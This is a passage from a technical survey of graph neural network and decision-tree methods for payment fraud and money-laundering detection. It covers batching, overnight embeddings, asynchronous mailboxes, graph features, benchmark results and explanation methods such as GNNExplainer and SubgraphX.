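Updating memory after every payment would waste most of a GPU's capacity, so Rossi and colleagues process events in batches of 200. Every prediction in a batch uses the same memory, which contains only events from earlier batches. If the memory already included a payment, it would leak the answer when the model predicts that payment. As a result, the score for the last payment in a batch doesn't reflect the 199 before it, except where the embedding step picks them up. They chose 200 as a compromise between speed and up-to-date memory. If one batch covered the whole data set, every prediction would use the initial memory of zero.

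Batching can also lose information permanently. By default, TGN's AGG keeps only the most recent message for each account in a batch and discards the others. Averaging the messages worked slightly better but made the model more than three times slower. B's memory after day 2 depends heavily on this choice and on where the batches begin and end:

| How the system processes the payments | B's memory after day 2 |
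|---|---|
| One at a time | 8.58 |
| The three transfers to B share a batch, messages averaged | 2.86 |
| The three transfers to B share a batch, most recent message kept | 2.78 |
| All payments from both days share a batch | 0.88 |

B's memory is 2.78, the same as if M3 had been the only payer. If all the payments are in one batch, the memories of M1, M2 and M3 are still 0 when the system computes the messages to B, so A's marker never reaches B. The embedding step makes up for some of the loss because it also uses an account's recent payments, ten in the standard version.

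A bank could use smaller batches in live scoring than in training. The model's memories would then be fresher, but they would also differ from those it was trained on.

An account's memory also goes stale when the account is inactive, because the memory changes only when the account takes part in an event. Suppose M1 receives money from ten newly opened accounts on day 3. M1's memory changes, but B's stays at 8.58 until B next makes or receives a payment, which may be months later. Rossi and colleagues designed the embedding step largely to fix this. When the model next scores B, this step combines B's old memory with the current memories of B's neighbours, including M1.

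### Computing most of the network overnight

eBay took a different approach and split the network in two. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks in Real-Time Fraud Detection with Lambda Architecture*, introduced the design as the Lambda Neural Network (LNN). "Lambda architecture" is an engineering term for a system that combines scheduled bulk processing with live processing.

As in xFraud, the graph links each purchase to its checkout details, such as the email address and phone number. A scheduled job runs every layer except the last and saves one embedding for each of these details in a key-value store, a database that looks up entries by exact key. When a new purchase arrives, the request already contains these details, so the system can look up their embeddings without querying the graph. The last layer then combines the embeddings with the purchase's own data to produce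 a score.

The split works because the edges between a new purchase and its details point only toward the purchase. The purchase sends no messages back until a later refresh, so it cannot change the embeddings used to score it or leak information into the score of an earlier purchase. With the same stored embeddings, running the two halves separately gives the same result as running the whole network at once.

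The 2021 design had an average precision of 0.492, against 0.408 for LightGBM, a standard implementation of gradient-boosted trees, but the paper includes no latency measurements. BRIGHT, the 2022 version, refreshes the embeddings once a day. Its average precision was 0.442, against 0.420 for a LightGBM model with more than 10,000 trees. The data sets differ, so the smaller gain may not mean the design got worse. Both designs encode a purchase's data with LightGBM before passing it to the network.

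Lu and colleagues timed BRIGHT on 10,000 payments:

| Model | Hardware | Average latency | P99 latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | CPU | 52 ms | 71 ms |
| Full GNN with live graph query | GPU | 182 ms | 251 ms |
| Full GNN with live graph query | CPU | 317 ms | 533 ms |
| BRIGHT | GPU | 54 ms | 73 ms |
| BRIGHT | CPU | 72 ms | 124 ms |

On a GPU, BRIGHT took 54 milliseconds, of which 52 were spent on the trees that encode the purchase and 2 on the live layer. BRIGHT saves more time over the full GNN as the network includes more distant neighbours. With neighbours up to six steps away, the P99 latency of the model calculation on a CPU was 1,336 milliseconds for the full GNN and 58 for BRIGHT's live layer.

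The weakness of this design is that its embeddings can be out of date. Suppose a bank applied it to the worked example and refreshed the embeddings at midnight. When M3 pays B on day 2, M3's embedding includes A's transfer from the day before, but B's includes nothing from M1 or M2. Under the toy rules, the model would compute 1.90 + 0.88 = 2.78, the same as for M2's transfer, without using the fact that three intermediaries have paid B. If a launderer moved the money from A to B within a single day, the calculation would also leave out A. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the design is not optimal for payment fraud that needs updates more than once a day.

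### What payment companies run now

The overnight split is still in use. Ant International's model, in production since June 2026, has about 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.7 billion are active for any one task. For each card payment, the system retrieves the recent history of the user, the card and the device, which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. It also looks up the user's latest stored embedding, which a separate job computes offline from a graph that links users to one another. The model then processes the histories live, taking 47 milliseconds on average and 80 at P99.

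Han and colleagues tested the model on about 30% of the platform's transactions from June to October 2026, with random assignment between it and two existing systems. All three could intervene in 0.5% of transactions. The full model's loss rate was 37.9% lower than XGBoost's and 24.1% lower than an earlier neural network's. In an offline test, removing the graph part cut average precision from 3.89% to 2.94%, and removing the payment histories cut it to 1.06%. So the stored graph embedding was useful, but the live histories mattered much more. The test does not show how much of that difference comes from the histories being fresher and how much from the kind of information they contain.

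Other platforms run the graph model outside the payment itself:

- At WeChat Pay, according to *Grad* (2025), blacklists and fixed rules check every user first and block any match at once. A graph model then analyses the users who pass.
- *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) describes a system at a major payment platform that runs every four hours. Its developers found continuous recomputation prohibitive at their scale, and they consider the delay acceptable because most fraud investigations take place 24 to 48 hours after the activity. Processing only new accounts and links cut the daily update from more than two hours to under 15 minutes.
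- The credit-risk model at Weixin Pay scores a million users in 2.78 seconds, Liu and colleagues report, and trains in off-peak hours, when GPUs are free.

Abolfadl's system scores each payment live, with a P99 latency of 8 milliseconds on a laptop processor without a GPU. However, it uses a set of decision trees, not the temporal graph network from the same study.

### Returning the score first

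A system can also score a payment immediately and update the graph information right afterwards, instead of waiting for a nightly job. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *APAN*, developed this asynchronous design with Ant Group for Alipay, where a payment goes through only after the anti-fraud system approves it.

Each account has a mailbox with room for ten "mails". When a payment arrives, the network reads the mailboxes of the payer and payee, weights the mails by their relevance to the account's last embedding, and computes the score. It does not query the graph. Once the score is out, a background process creates a new mail, which in the simplest form is a sum:

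mail = zᵢ + e(i,j) + zⱼ

It delivers this mail to accounts within two steps of the payer and payee, choosing the most recent neighbours. Full mailboxes drop their oldest mail.

In the worked example, M3's mailbox already holds a mail about A's transfer when M3 pays B. B's mailbox holds mails about the transfers from M1 and M2, if the background process has delivered them. The score can therefore reflect all three transfers on the day they happen. The mail about M3's payment also goes to A, so the score for A's next payment reflects where the earlier money went. TGN would leave A's memory unchanged, because A took no part in M3's payment.

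Mailboxes also help when records arrive late. If a bank's computers process M1's payment to B before A's payment to M1, a recurrent memory adds 1.12 to B instead of 3.02, and the error stays. The network sorts mails by timestamp when it reads a mailbox, so it still reads a late mail in the right order.

Wang and colleagues found that their model was nearly as accurate as TGN on Wikipedia data and took about an eighth of the time per batch, not counting background work. On 2.8 million Alipay transactions among 762,000 accounts over 14 days, its ROC-AUC was 83.4%, compared with 84.0% for TGN, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

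With this design, the age of the information depends on traffic. On a quiet day the mails may arrive almost at once. During a shopping peak the background queue grows and the mailboxes fall behind, although customers don't notice the delay. A ring of accounts that moves money quickly benefits from this delay, because the model could score two transfers to B, made a moment apart, before either mail arrives.

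### What the stored vector costs an investigator

An investigator cannot turn a memory back into a list of payments. B's 8.58 came from seven payments that began with a new account, but a single transfer of 85,800 euros from an old account with no history would also have left B with 8.58. Real memory vectors have many more numbers, but their length is fixed while the list of payments keeps growing, and MEM mixes each payment with everything before it. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier explanation methods treat the final memory as fixed, so they assign no importance to the past payments that shaped it. A later section covers methods for tracing memory back to payments, including the one from that paper.

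A mailbox is easier to interpret because it holds ten separate items. Wang and colleagues suggest using the network's weights to identify the most influential mail. This works only for payments still in the mailbox, and the system averages mails that reach an account in the same batch.

Stored embeddings create a different problem, because the graph changes after a payment is scored. Suppose the midnight system raises an alert on M3's transfer, and an investigator opens the case on day 3. The screen shows all six large transfers, so the investigator reasonably concludes that the detector found the scatter-gather. But the score was based on M3's link to a new account and on one payment. The suspicious activity report would describe the movement of money correctly but give the wrong reason for the alert, which would mislead a supervisor who wants to know whether the detector can find scatter-gathers.

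Cancelled transfers can cause a mismatch in the other direction. If a detector updates its memory when the order arrives, and the payee's bank then fails to confirm within ten seconds, the payer gets the money back but the memory still contains the payment. TGN can process a deletion by sending another message to both accounts, but this doesn't restore their old vectors.

Banks can limit these problems by recording what the model used at the moment of the decision. Abolfadl's system logs the model version, feature definitions, code version and any explanation generated, and links the entries so that later changes can be detected. Storing the account vectors takes little space. With 172 numbers per account at standard precision, the two vectors behind a payment need about 1.4 kilobytes, or 1.4 gigabytes for a million payments.

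The log must also identify the exact software. Abolfadl converted a trained tree model to a portable format that uses less precise arithmetic. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the alert threshold of about 0.0004 was so low that 774 of 303,129 decisions changed and the number of alerts rose by 12%. If a bank replays an old payment in the converted model, the original alert could disappear or a new one could appear.

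With the saved vectors and the same software, a bank can reproduce the score but cannot list the payments behind it. To list them for a system like BRIGHT, the bank would also need the copy of the graph from which the nightly job computed the embeddings. For a model with memory, it would need every payment that has influenced the account's vector, in the same order and batches in which the system processed them.

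## Graph features with decision trees as the cheaper alternative

Anyone with access to B's records can count the accounts that paid it, whereas nobody can turn an account's stored vector back into payments. An alternative to the GNN uses such counts. Software measures the payment graph around each payment, for instance by counting cycles, fan-ins and scatter-gathers, and adds the results to the payment's record as extra columns. Gradient-boosted trees then score the record by adding up hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges* (2026), an article in the trade outlet PYMNTS, reports that most bank fraud systems already use gradient-boosted trees.

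### Counting patterns around each payment

Blanuša, Cravero Baraja and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Feature Preprocessor*, describe IBM's software library for this job. The library holds recent payments in memory as a graph, discards those older than a set time window, and computes three kinds of numbers for each new payment:

- the fan-in and fan-out of the payer and payee, meaning how many different accounts have paid them and how many they have paid
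- the number of larger patterns that include the payment, with cycles sorted by length and scatter-gathers by their number of intermediaries
- statistics on the two accounts' payments, such as the total, average and variance of the amounts

The library finds scatter-gathers by comparing lists of accounts. When M3 pays B in the worked example, the library treats M3 as a possible intermediary, looks up who has paid M3, and finds only A. It then compares the accounts that A has paid with the accounts that have paid B. Both lists contain M1, M2 and M3. Two shared accounts are enough for a scatter-gather, so the library records one with three intermediaries. It also searches with B as the possible intermediary and finds nothing, because B has not paid anyone yet.

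If the payments arrive one at a time, M1's transfer to B completes no pattern, M2's completes a scatter-gather with two intermediaries, and M3's completes one with three.

In their laundering tests, Blanuša and colleagues searched for scatter-gathers within a six-hour window. The example runs over two days, so its scatter-gather count would probably be zero, and a launderer can defeat the feature by waiting overnight. A longer window would catch more, but the search would take longer. The published algorithm also checks only that the payments fall within the window, not that money reached an intermediary before it left, so the count can include coincidental patterns.

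On a server processor, the library took 30 milliseconds on average to process a batch of 128 payments and 148 milliseconds for a batch of 2,048. The larger batch size gives about 13,800 payments per second, more than the GNNs in the same tests achieved on a GPU. However, Egressy and colleagues report more than 18,000 payments per second for their adapted network on one GPU.

Training time differs much more. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) reports about 5 minutes for XGBoost on an ordinary processor and 2 to 3 hours for two GNNs on a GPU. However, XGBoost was not given pattern counts in that study. The banking system in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) uses fan-in, fan-out and the share of incoming money that an account passes on. Its developers chose these features over a GNN because the system has to score payments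 on ordinary processors within strict time limits.

### A readable score for smurfing

Smurfing means splitting a large sum into smaller transfers through many people's accounts, so that no single transfer triggers a reporting rule. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, measure how closely an account's surroundings resemble this pattern. Their basic score ignores the direction of payments and uses only the accounts one and two steps away:

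score = D₂ − (l₁D₁ + l₃D₃) / (l₁ + l₃)

D₂ is the share of possible links between the one-step and two-step accounts that exist. D₁ is the same share among the two-step accounts, and D₃ among the one-step accounts. The weights l₁ and l₃ grow with the number of possible links in each group. In a pure scatter-gather, every intermediary connects to both ends and no intermediaries pay each other, so the score is 1. The lowest possible score is −1.

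With only the six large transfers in the graph, B scores 1. M1's employer and M2's grocer add two more accounts at two steps from B. Five of the nine possible links between the one-step and two-step accounts now exist, so the score falls to 5/9, or 0.56. B's rent payment on day 3 adds a landlord at one step, which raises the number of possible links to 12 and lowers the score to 5/12, or 0.42. Deprez and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as an alert, so B would raise an alert on day 2 but not on day 3. An investigator can redo this arithmetic with a list of accounts. A launderer can do the same and add innocent payments until the score no longer exceeds 0.5.

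Deprez and colleagues tested the score on AMLworld's simulated payments. They also gave decision trees the score and statistics on the neighbours' scores, and compared the results with GraphSAGE, a standard GNN. The table shows PR-AUC in percent. An account counts as a launderer if more than 10% of its payments are laundering.

| Model | All laundering, 5 million payments | Scatter-gather only, 5 million payments | Scatter-gather only, 176 million payments |
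|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Best tree model on the scores | 5.05 | 32.41 | 0.05 |
| GraphSAGE, number of links only | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| GraphSAGE with amounts and payment counts | 41.70 | 26.45 | 32.09 |

On the smaller data set, the trees beat a GNN that had only the graph's structure. They also beat the GNN with more inputs at finding the pattern they were designed for, but they failed on the larger data set. GraphSAGE's performance came mostly from the amounts and payment counts, which the smurfing score leaves out. Deprez and colleagues split the accounts at random rather than by date, so none of these figures measures performance on future payments.

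Hubs are a problem here, as they are for GNNs. To keep neighbourhoods small, Deprez and colleagues first divide the graph into communities and delete the links between communities. This removed about a third of the laundering payments in the smaller data set, including 57% of those in gather-scatter patterns but only 4% of those in scatter-gathers. A single bank has a worse problem, because it sees on average only 7% of its customers' two-step neighbourhoods. With that view, the score did not detect launderers reliably.

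### Dividing a score among its features

A person can follow one small decision tree but not the sum of several hundred. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total among the inputs. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share a group's winnings fairly among its members. In a detector, the features are the members and the score is the winnings. For feature i:

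φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest take values from comparison payments. The formula gives the average amount by which feature i raises the score, over every order in which the features could be added.

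Suppose a small tree model scores M3's payment to B using two features: the payment completes a scatter-gather with three intermediaries, and B has received 26,400 euros that day. The comparison is an ordinary payment with neither property. The model's scores are:

| Features with their actual values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 |
| Scatter-gather only | 0.20 |
| Amount received only | 0.10 |
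| Both | 0.70 |

There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

φ(scatter-gather) = ½ (0.20 − 0.01) + ½ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.395

φ(amount) = ½ (0.10 − 0.01) + ½ (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.295

The two values add up to 0.69, the difference between the alert's score and the comparison's. This makes Shapley values attractive for a case file, because they leave no part of the score unexplained.

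However, the result depends on the comparison. If the bank compares the payment with one to a business that takes in 26,400 euros every day, the amount is no longer unusual. The comparison score is then 0.10, the scatter-gather gets all of the remaining 0.60, and the amount gets nothing. Neither calculation is wrong, so a bank has to record which comparison it used.

The number of sets grows enormous with many features. The 29 in Abolfadl's system, for example, would require 268 million sets for each feature. The SHAP software library avoids this for tree models with a faster algorithm that works through the branches directly, which is a practical reason to pair Shapley values with trees.

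### What an investigator can check

Blanuša and colleagues used SHAP to explain one AMLworld alert. The two most important features were the number of two-step cycles in time order and a total of the money the receiving account had taken in. An investigator can look for both in the bank's records, where a two-step cycle should appear as a payment to another account followed by a payment back.

The feature table gives only the count, though, so the investigator still has to find the payments. The library identifies the accounts in each scatter-gather during its search, so a bank could easily save that list with the alert.

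Checking the records confirms that the pattern exists, but not that the feature contributed 0.395 to the score, because that figure depends on the model and the comparison. Overlapping features make the shares even harder to interpret. B's three payers increase both its fan-in and its scatter-gather count, so Shapley values split the credit between two features that describe much the same fact.

The features that help detection most are weak grounds for suspicion. On the AMLworld data set with 5 million payments, XGBoost's F1 was 19.8 with only the payment's own data. Adding fan-in and fan-out raised it to 56.9, cycles and scatter-gathers to 58.6, and account statistics to 63.2. Most of the improvement came from counting counterparties, and legitimate accounts such as employers and shops also have many counterparties.

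### Trees against networks on simulated laundering

AMLworld is the main benchmark for this comparison. In it, Altman and colleagues simulate people, companies and banks that pay wages, buy supplies and own shares in one another. Some earn money from nine kinds of crime, including drugs, smuggling and extortion. The simulator tracks the illicit money from its source and labels every later transfer of it as laundering. If a criminal pays out 100 dollars and the recipient spends 50 of it, the second payment is also labelled as laundering.

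In the largest low-crime data set, 1 in 21,440 payments belongs to a gather-scatter or scatter-gather pattern. Researchers who searched the real records of a large Italian bank for those patterns found a similar rate, about 1 in 21,000.

On these data, Egressy and colleagues compared GIN, a plain GNN, with Multi-GIN, which adds the reverse messages, neighbour labels and central-account marker described earlier. Their strongest model, Multi-PNA+EU, combines several kinds of aggregation and also keeps a state for each payment. The table compares these networks with XGBoost by F1 on the illicit class, in percent. The last column covers real payments to phishing accounts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

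| Model | High-crime, 5 million payments | Low-crime, 7 million | High-crime, 32 million | Low-crime, 32 million | Ethereum phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, payment data only | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20.1 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| XGBoost with graph features | 63.2 | 27.3 | 65.7 | 28.2 | 49.4 |
| GIN | 28.7 | 7.9 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 26.9 |
| Multi-GIN | 57.2 | 22.1 | 56.2 | 14.6 | 42.9 |
| Multi-PNA+EU | 68.2 | 33.1 | 66.5 | 36.1 | 66.6 |

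Graph features more than tripled XGBoost's F1 on the high-crime data, and XGBoost with these features beat Multi-GIN in every comparison. Multi-PNA+EU scored 5 to 8 points higher still on three of the four simulated data sets, but its 0.8-point lead on the fourth is smaller than the variation between training runs.

This comparison has two biases with opposite effects. The same IBM group worked on the simulator, the feature library and the networks, and the library counts several of the shapes that the simulator plants. Egressy and colleagues acknowledge that this helps the trees. That advantage may explain why the best network's lead is much larger on Ethereum, where nobody planted the patterns.

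The other bias favours the networks, which could use the whole test set, including payments later than the one they were scoring. Blanuša and colleagues measured this effect for trees. On Ethereum, XGBoost with graph features scored 49.4 when the library received all the test payments at once, but only 37.0 when they arrived in batches of 128. The network's 66.6 would probably also fall in live use, but no one has measured by how much.

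The choice of simulator also matters. *TransXion* (2026) reports the average precision of the same tree methods on several simulated data sets. XGBoost scored 0.92 on AMLSim (AMLworld's predecessor), 0.38 on AMLworld and 0.17 on the new TransXion data. LightGBM, which works in much the same way, scored 0.20 on AMLSim. A comparison that uses one simulator and one tree library can therefore make trees look very good or very poor.

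### Results on other graphs

*GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on ten real data sets, including financial networks, product reviews and social media. Its tree models use a simpler kind of graph feature. A fixed rule, such as averaging, combines each node's data with that of its neighbours. Unlike in a GNN, this step has no trained weights. Repeating it brings in data from more distant neighbours, and the trees receive all the versions of each node's data.

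With default settings and plenty of labels, XGBoost with these features beat the best GNN by an average of 12.9 points of PR-AUC. After tuning, one of the two tree models still came first on six of the ten data sets. Tang and colleagues suggest that trees do better because fraudulent accounts tend to form several small, scattered clusters among normal ones. Trees can fit jagged boundaries around each cluster, while the final layer of a GNN tends to produce smooth ones.

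The financial data sets give a less uniform picture:

| Data set | Best tree model with neighbour data | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|
| T-Finance, transactions | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Elliptic, Bitcoin | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| DGraph-Fin, loan guarantors | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The figures are PR-AUC in percent after tuning. The trees have a large lead only on Elliptic. Šafář and colleagues showed that its input features contain information from after the test period. GNNs were also competitive on data sets whose features come from text. The benchmark classifies accounts or transactions in graphs without timestamps, so it cannot show whether trees or GNNs work better on live payments.

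In *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?*, Yu and Ha (2026) used graphs with timestamps to predict who would interact next, not to find fraud. Their predictor used a few explicit rules, such as whether two parties had interacted before, how recently, and at what intervals. It achieved much of the performance of strong neural models on four data sets.

They then let the weight of one rule depend on whether another applied, which recovered 55% to 73% of the cases that only the neural models had got right. Decision trees represent such conditions naturally, since they check each condition only if the results of earlier checks lead to it. Trees with good temporal features could therefore plausibly close part of the gap in fraud detection too.

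### The KONTOGRAPH simulation

Abolfadl compared trees with a temporal graph network on simulated instant euro payments. The simulation covers 270 days, 6,576 accounts and 1,562,860 payments in a German retail economy, with salaries paid on the last business day of the month and fewer payments on public holidays. The simulated criminals use five schemes, including mule networks, circular flows and layering chains. Each scheme also has an evasive version that uses delays, new accounts and amounts below reporting thresholds.

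The simulation also imitates the way banks learn about crime. A criminal payment gets a confirmed label only if a simulated set of rules flags it and an investigator agrees. This happened for 14.5% of the 2,995 criminal payments. The test period contains 303,129 payments and 44 confirmed positives. The four main models compare as follows:

| Model | PR-AUC | 95% interval | Recall at 200 alerts a day | Cost per 10,000 payments |
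|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM trees | 0.0053 | 0.0030–0.0079 | 0.909 | €20,459 |
| With a static graph added | 0.0144 | 0.0064–0.0319 | 0.795 | €53,529 |
| Temporal graph network without memory | 0.0734 | 0.0348–0.1353 | 0.773 | €21,627 |
| Temporal graph network with memory | 0.1717 | 0.1011–0.2445 | 0.909 | €19,997 |

The network with memory has a PR-AUC 32 times that of the trees, and adding memory alone more than doubles the network's score. In a second training run with a different random seed, memory raised the score less, from 0.0955 to 0.1555. At 200 alerts a day, however, the trees and the network with memory each caught 40 of the 44 confirmed cases, and their costs differed by about 2%. The cost estimate includes 35 euros for each investigation, 12 euros for inconvenience to the customer, and the losses that detection fails to prevent.

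The two results are consistent because 200 alerts a day is a generous limit for this dataset. The simulated economy makes about 5,800 payments a day, so investigators can open roughly 3.5% of them. Both models rank most of the confirmed cases in that 3.5%. The network ranks them nearer the top, which raises PR-AUC but does not change the number caught. A bank with a million payments a day and the same 200 alerts could open only 0.02% of them. The network's better ranking could matter a great deal there, although Abolfadl did not test a tighter limit.

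The static graph model has the opposite problem. Its PR-AUC is almost three times that of the trees, but it caught only 35 cases and cost 2.6 times as much. Abolfadl concludes that banks should choose a model by expected cost and use PR-AUC for diagnosis. *DOiT* (2026) reports a similar conflict on AMLworld. Two GNNs ranked payments better than CLeAR, a rival account score, but 89 of CLeAR's top 100 accounts were positives, compared with 83 and 82 for the GNNs. The conflict did not appear in every setting tested. Shahbazi and colleagues' best GNN also beat XGBoost on PR-AUC but had lower precision at its chosen threshold.

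KONTOGRAPH does not fully test decision trees with graph features, because its trees used 29 features built from account totals and counts over time windows, not counts of cycles or scatter-gathers. Its recall figures are also imprecise, because with 44 positives, detecting one more case changes recall by more than two percentage points.

The labels are also incomplete. If crime is spread evenly over time, the test period contains roughly 580 criminal payments, of which 500 or more are unconfirmed. Flagging one of these counts as a false alarm. Evasive schemes are confirmed about half as often as standard ones, so the test gives less credit for catching them. Abolfadl wrote both the simulation and the detector, and acknowledges that the planted schemes may be easier to separate from normal payments than real schemes are.

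### Feeding network embeddings to the trees

Some designs try to combine the accuracy of a GNN with the readability of trees by connecting the two. NVIDIA's *Supercharging Fraud Detection in Financial Services with Graph Neural Networks (Updated)* (2024) describes one in which GraphSAGE turns each transaction into an embedding and XGBoost computes the fraud score from it. The example configuration has one network layer with 16 hidden channels, samples up to 16 neighbours and trains 1,536 trees.

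NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs that run such systems, lists "the explainability of decision trees" among the benefits. The company gives no accuracy figures and acknowledges that plain XGBoost can do better on some data sets.

The claim about explainability does not hold for the embedding. Shapley values work on any input, so SHAP can report that the seventh number in the embedding contributed 0.40 to an alert. But an investigator cannot look up that number in a bank's records, because it blends the amounts and histories of several accounts, like B's state of 2.64 in the toy network. After retraining, the number may represent something else, so investigators can't learn its meaning from experience either.

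Shapley values add up, so if the trees receive both the network's embedding and readable features such as the amount, a bank could sum the values for all the embedding's numbers to see how much of the score came from the network and how much from the readable features. This would help a supervisor judge how far a detector relies on the network, but it would not tell the investigator which payments to examine.

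PYMNTS illustrates NVIDIA's idea with a $47 gas station purchase that looks normal until the bank notices that the same phone appears in 60 other disputed charges that week. That count is a persuasive reason for an alert, and a bank could compute it directly, give it to the trees and show it to the investigator. If the evidence exists only in the embedding, the bank has to trace it back through the neural network to particular payments, and the trees on top don't make that easier.

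## Finding the payments behind an alert

A post-hoc explanation identifies the payments that produced a score, after the model is trained and without changing it. B's alert has seven candidate payments: A's three transfers to the intermediaries, the intermediaries' three transfers to B, and M1's salary. A good explanation would include the six large transfers and the fact that A's account is new, but not the salary.

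Most methods return an edge mask, a weight between 0 and 1 on each payment that indicates how much it mattered to the score. Some run a new search for each alert, which takes seconds or minutes. Others train an explainer in advance and can then explain each alert in milliseconds. Either way, the method has to run on the same payments the detector used, so a bank that samples neighbours has to save the sample.

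### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. eBay's xFraud detector uses this method. Its objective is:

maximise MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Y is the model's prediction, and S is a candidate subset of the payments and the data on the accounts involved. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and MI is mutual information, the amount by which the subset reduces that uncertainty. H(Y) is constant because the trained model is fixed, so the task is to find the subset that leaves the least uncertainty about Y.

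The number of subsets grows from 128 for seven payments to more than 10⁴⁹ for 165, so trying them all is impossible for large groups. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each payment with a mask, which an optimiser can adjust gradually.

The objective is also flawed because entropy measures how certain a prediction is, whichever class it favors. In the worked example, B scores 0.007 with no payments, so the model is almost certain that B is innocent and the entropy is 0.04. With all seven payments, B scores 0.65 and the entropy is also 0.65. Taken literally, the objective would therefore choose an empty graph as the explanation for the alert.

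The loss that the method minimises in practice avoids this by asking for the alert itself:

loss = −log P(alert | masked graph) + a × (sum of the weights) + b × (sum of the weights' entropies)

The first term is small when the masked graph still produces a high score. The size term, weighted by a, favours explanations with fewer payments. The entropy term, weighted by b, is largest when a payment's mask value is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it pushes each value towards one or the other.

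For B, the loss works out as follows. The entropy term is zero in every row because each payment is fully in or out.

| Payments kept | B's score | −log of the score | Loss with a = 0.1 | Loss with a = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| The six large transfers | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Four transfers, through M2 and M3 | 0.21 | 1.57 | 1.97 | 1.59 |
| The three transfers into B | 0.09 | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.47 |
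| None | 0.01 | 5.01 | 5.01 | 5.01 |

With a size weight of 0.1, the explanation contains only the six large transfers. With 0.005, the value that Ying and colleagues used, it also includes the salary, because the salary's small contribution to the score outweighs the penalty for including it. They also cap the size of each explanation. On test graphs with planted patterns, they set the cap to the true size of the pattern, which a bank would not know.

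GNNExplainer learns a similar mask for the accounts' data. Hiding the account-age marker lowers B's score to 0.29, so the mask keeps the marker. An investigator would then learn which payments mattered and that account age did too.

The method has to learn a new mask for every alert, because the mask has one entry for each payment in B's neighbourhood and these entries don't apply to other accounts. Each explanation takes 100 to 300 rounds of optimisation, and each round runs the detector forwards and backwards. Ying and colleagues considered this efficient because their neighbourhoods had fewer than 100 nodes, but a neighbourhood can have 4,150 nodes when a three-layer detector samples 25, 15 and 10 neighbours at successive layers.

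Hieu (2023) points out that the mask also does not show whether something raises or lowers the score. A regular salary might lower a real detector's score, but the investigator would see only a weight. Hieu's bachelor's dissertation, *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, uses synthetic payments from J.P. Morgan and adds Shapley values, which can be negative, for the account data and the edges.

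### SubgraphX

A mask gives each payment its own weight, so the payments with the highest weights may not form a connected trail. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which searches only connected pieces of the graph.

The search starts with the whole neighbourhood and removes one account at a time, together with its links. If the graph falls apart, the search keeps the largest piece. It continues until the piece is below a size limit, then starts again from the top. At each step it chooses the removal a that maximises:

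Q(a) + λ × R(a) × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of a)

Q(a) is the average result of earlier searches that made this removal, R(a) is the score of the piece that remains, and λ sets the balance between them. The R(a) term shrinks each time the search tries a removal, so the search also explores removals it has tried less often. This technique is called Monte Carlo tree search.

To score a piece, SubgraphX uses Shapley values. The whole piece counts as one contributor, and every other account within reach counts as another. In the example, the piece with A, B and the three intermediaries leaves only M1's employer outside. If leaving out an account also removes its payments, and B always stays, the piece scores:

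½ (0.620 − 0.007) + ½ (0.648 − 0.007) = 0.627

The first bracket is the gain from adding the piece when the employer is absent, and the second is the gain when the employer is present.

With a limit of four accounts, the best piece is A, M1, M2 and B, which scores 0.42, while M1, M2, M3 and B score 0.36. The explanation would correctly trace the money back to A but leave out the intermediary M3.

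The published version excludes accounts by setting their data to zero, but it leaves their links in place. The intermediaries' data in the toy network are already zero, so excluding them this way would have no effect. To use the method on payments, a bank would have to blank the payment amounts too.

SubgraphX is slow, even though it considers only accounts within the graph neural network's reach and estimates each Shapley value from 100 random samples. Yuan and colleagues timed it on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, and it took 77.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer. Exact Shapley values took more than 10 hours.

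SubgraphX took longer than GNNExplainer in that test but gave better explanations. Its fidelity, the drop in the model's prediction after removing the selected part, was 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer.

In a separate test, trying to remove the most connected nodes first reduced the time from 107 seconds to 22 and fidelity from 0.66 to 0.61. On a payment graph, this shortcut would help by discarding electricity companies early, but it could also discard an account that collects money from dozens of mules.

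### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change that would take the score below the alert threshold. For B, removing one payment is enough:

| Payment removed | B's score |
|---|---|
| M1 to B | 0.21 |
| M2 to B, or M3 to B | 0.23 |
| A to any one intermediary | 0.42 |
| M1's salary | 0.62 |

An investigator can check such a statement against the account. But six answers are equally short, and a method that returns only one would identify a single transfer and miss the scatter-gather pattern.

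Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for counterfactuals by deleting edges. Their method gives every edge a number, turns it into a 0 or 1 by rounding, and runs the original detector on the edges that remain. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce:

loss = L_pred + β × L_dist

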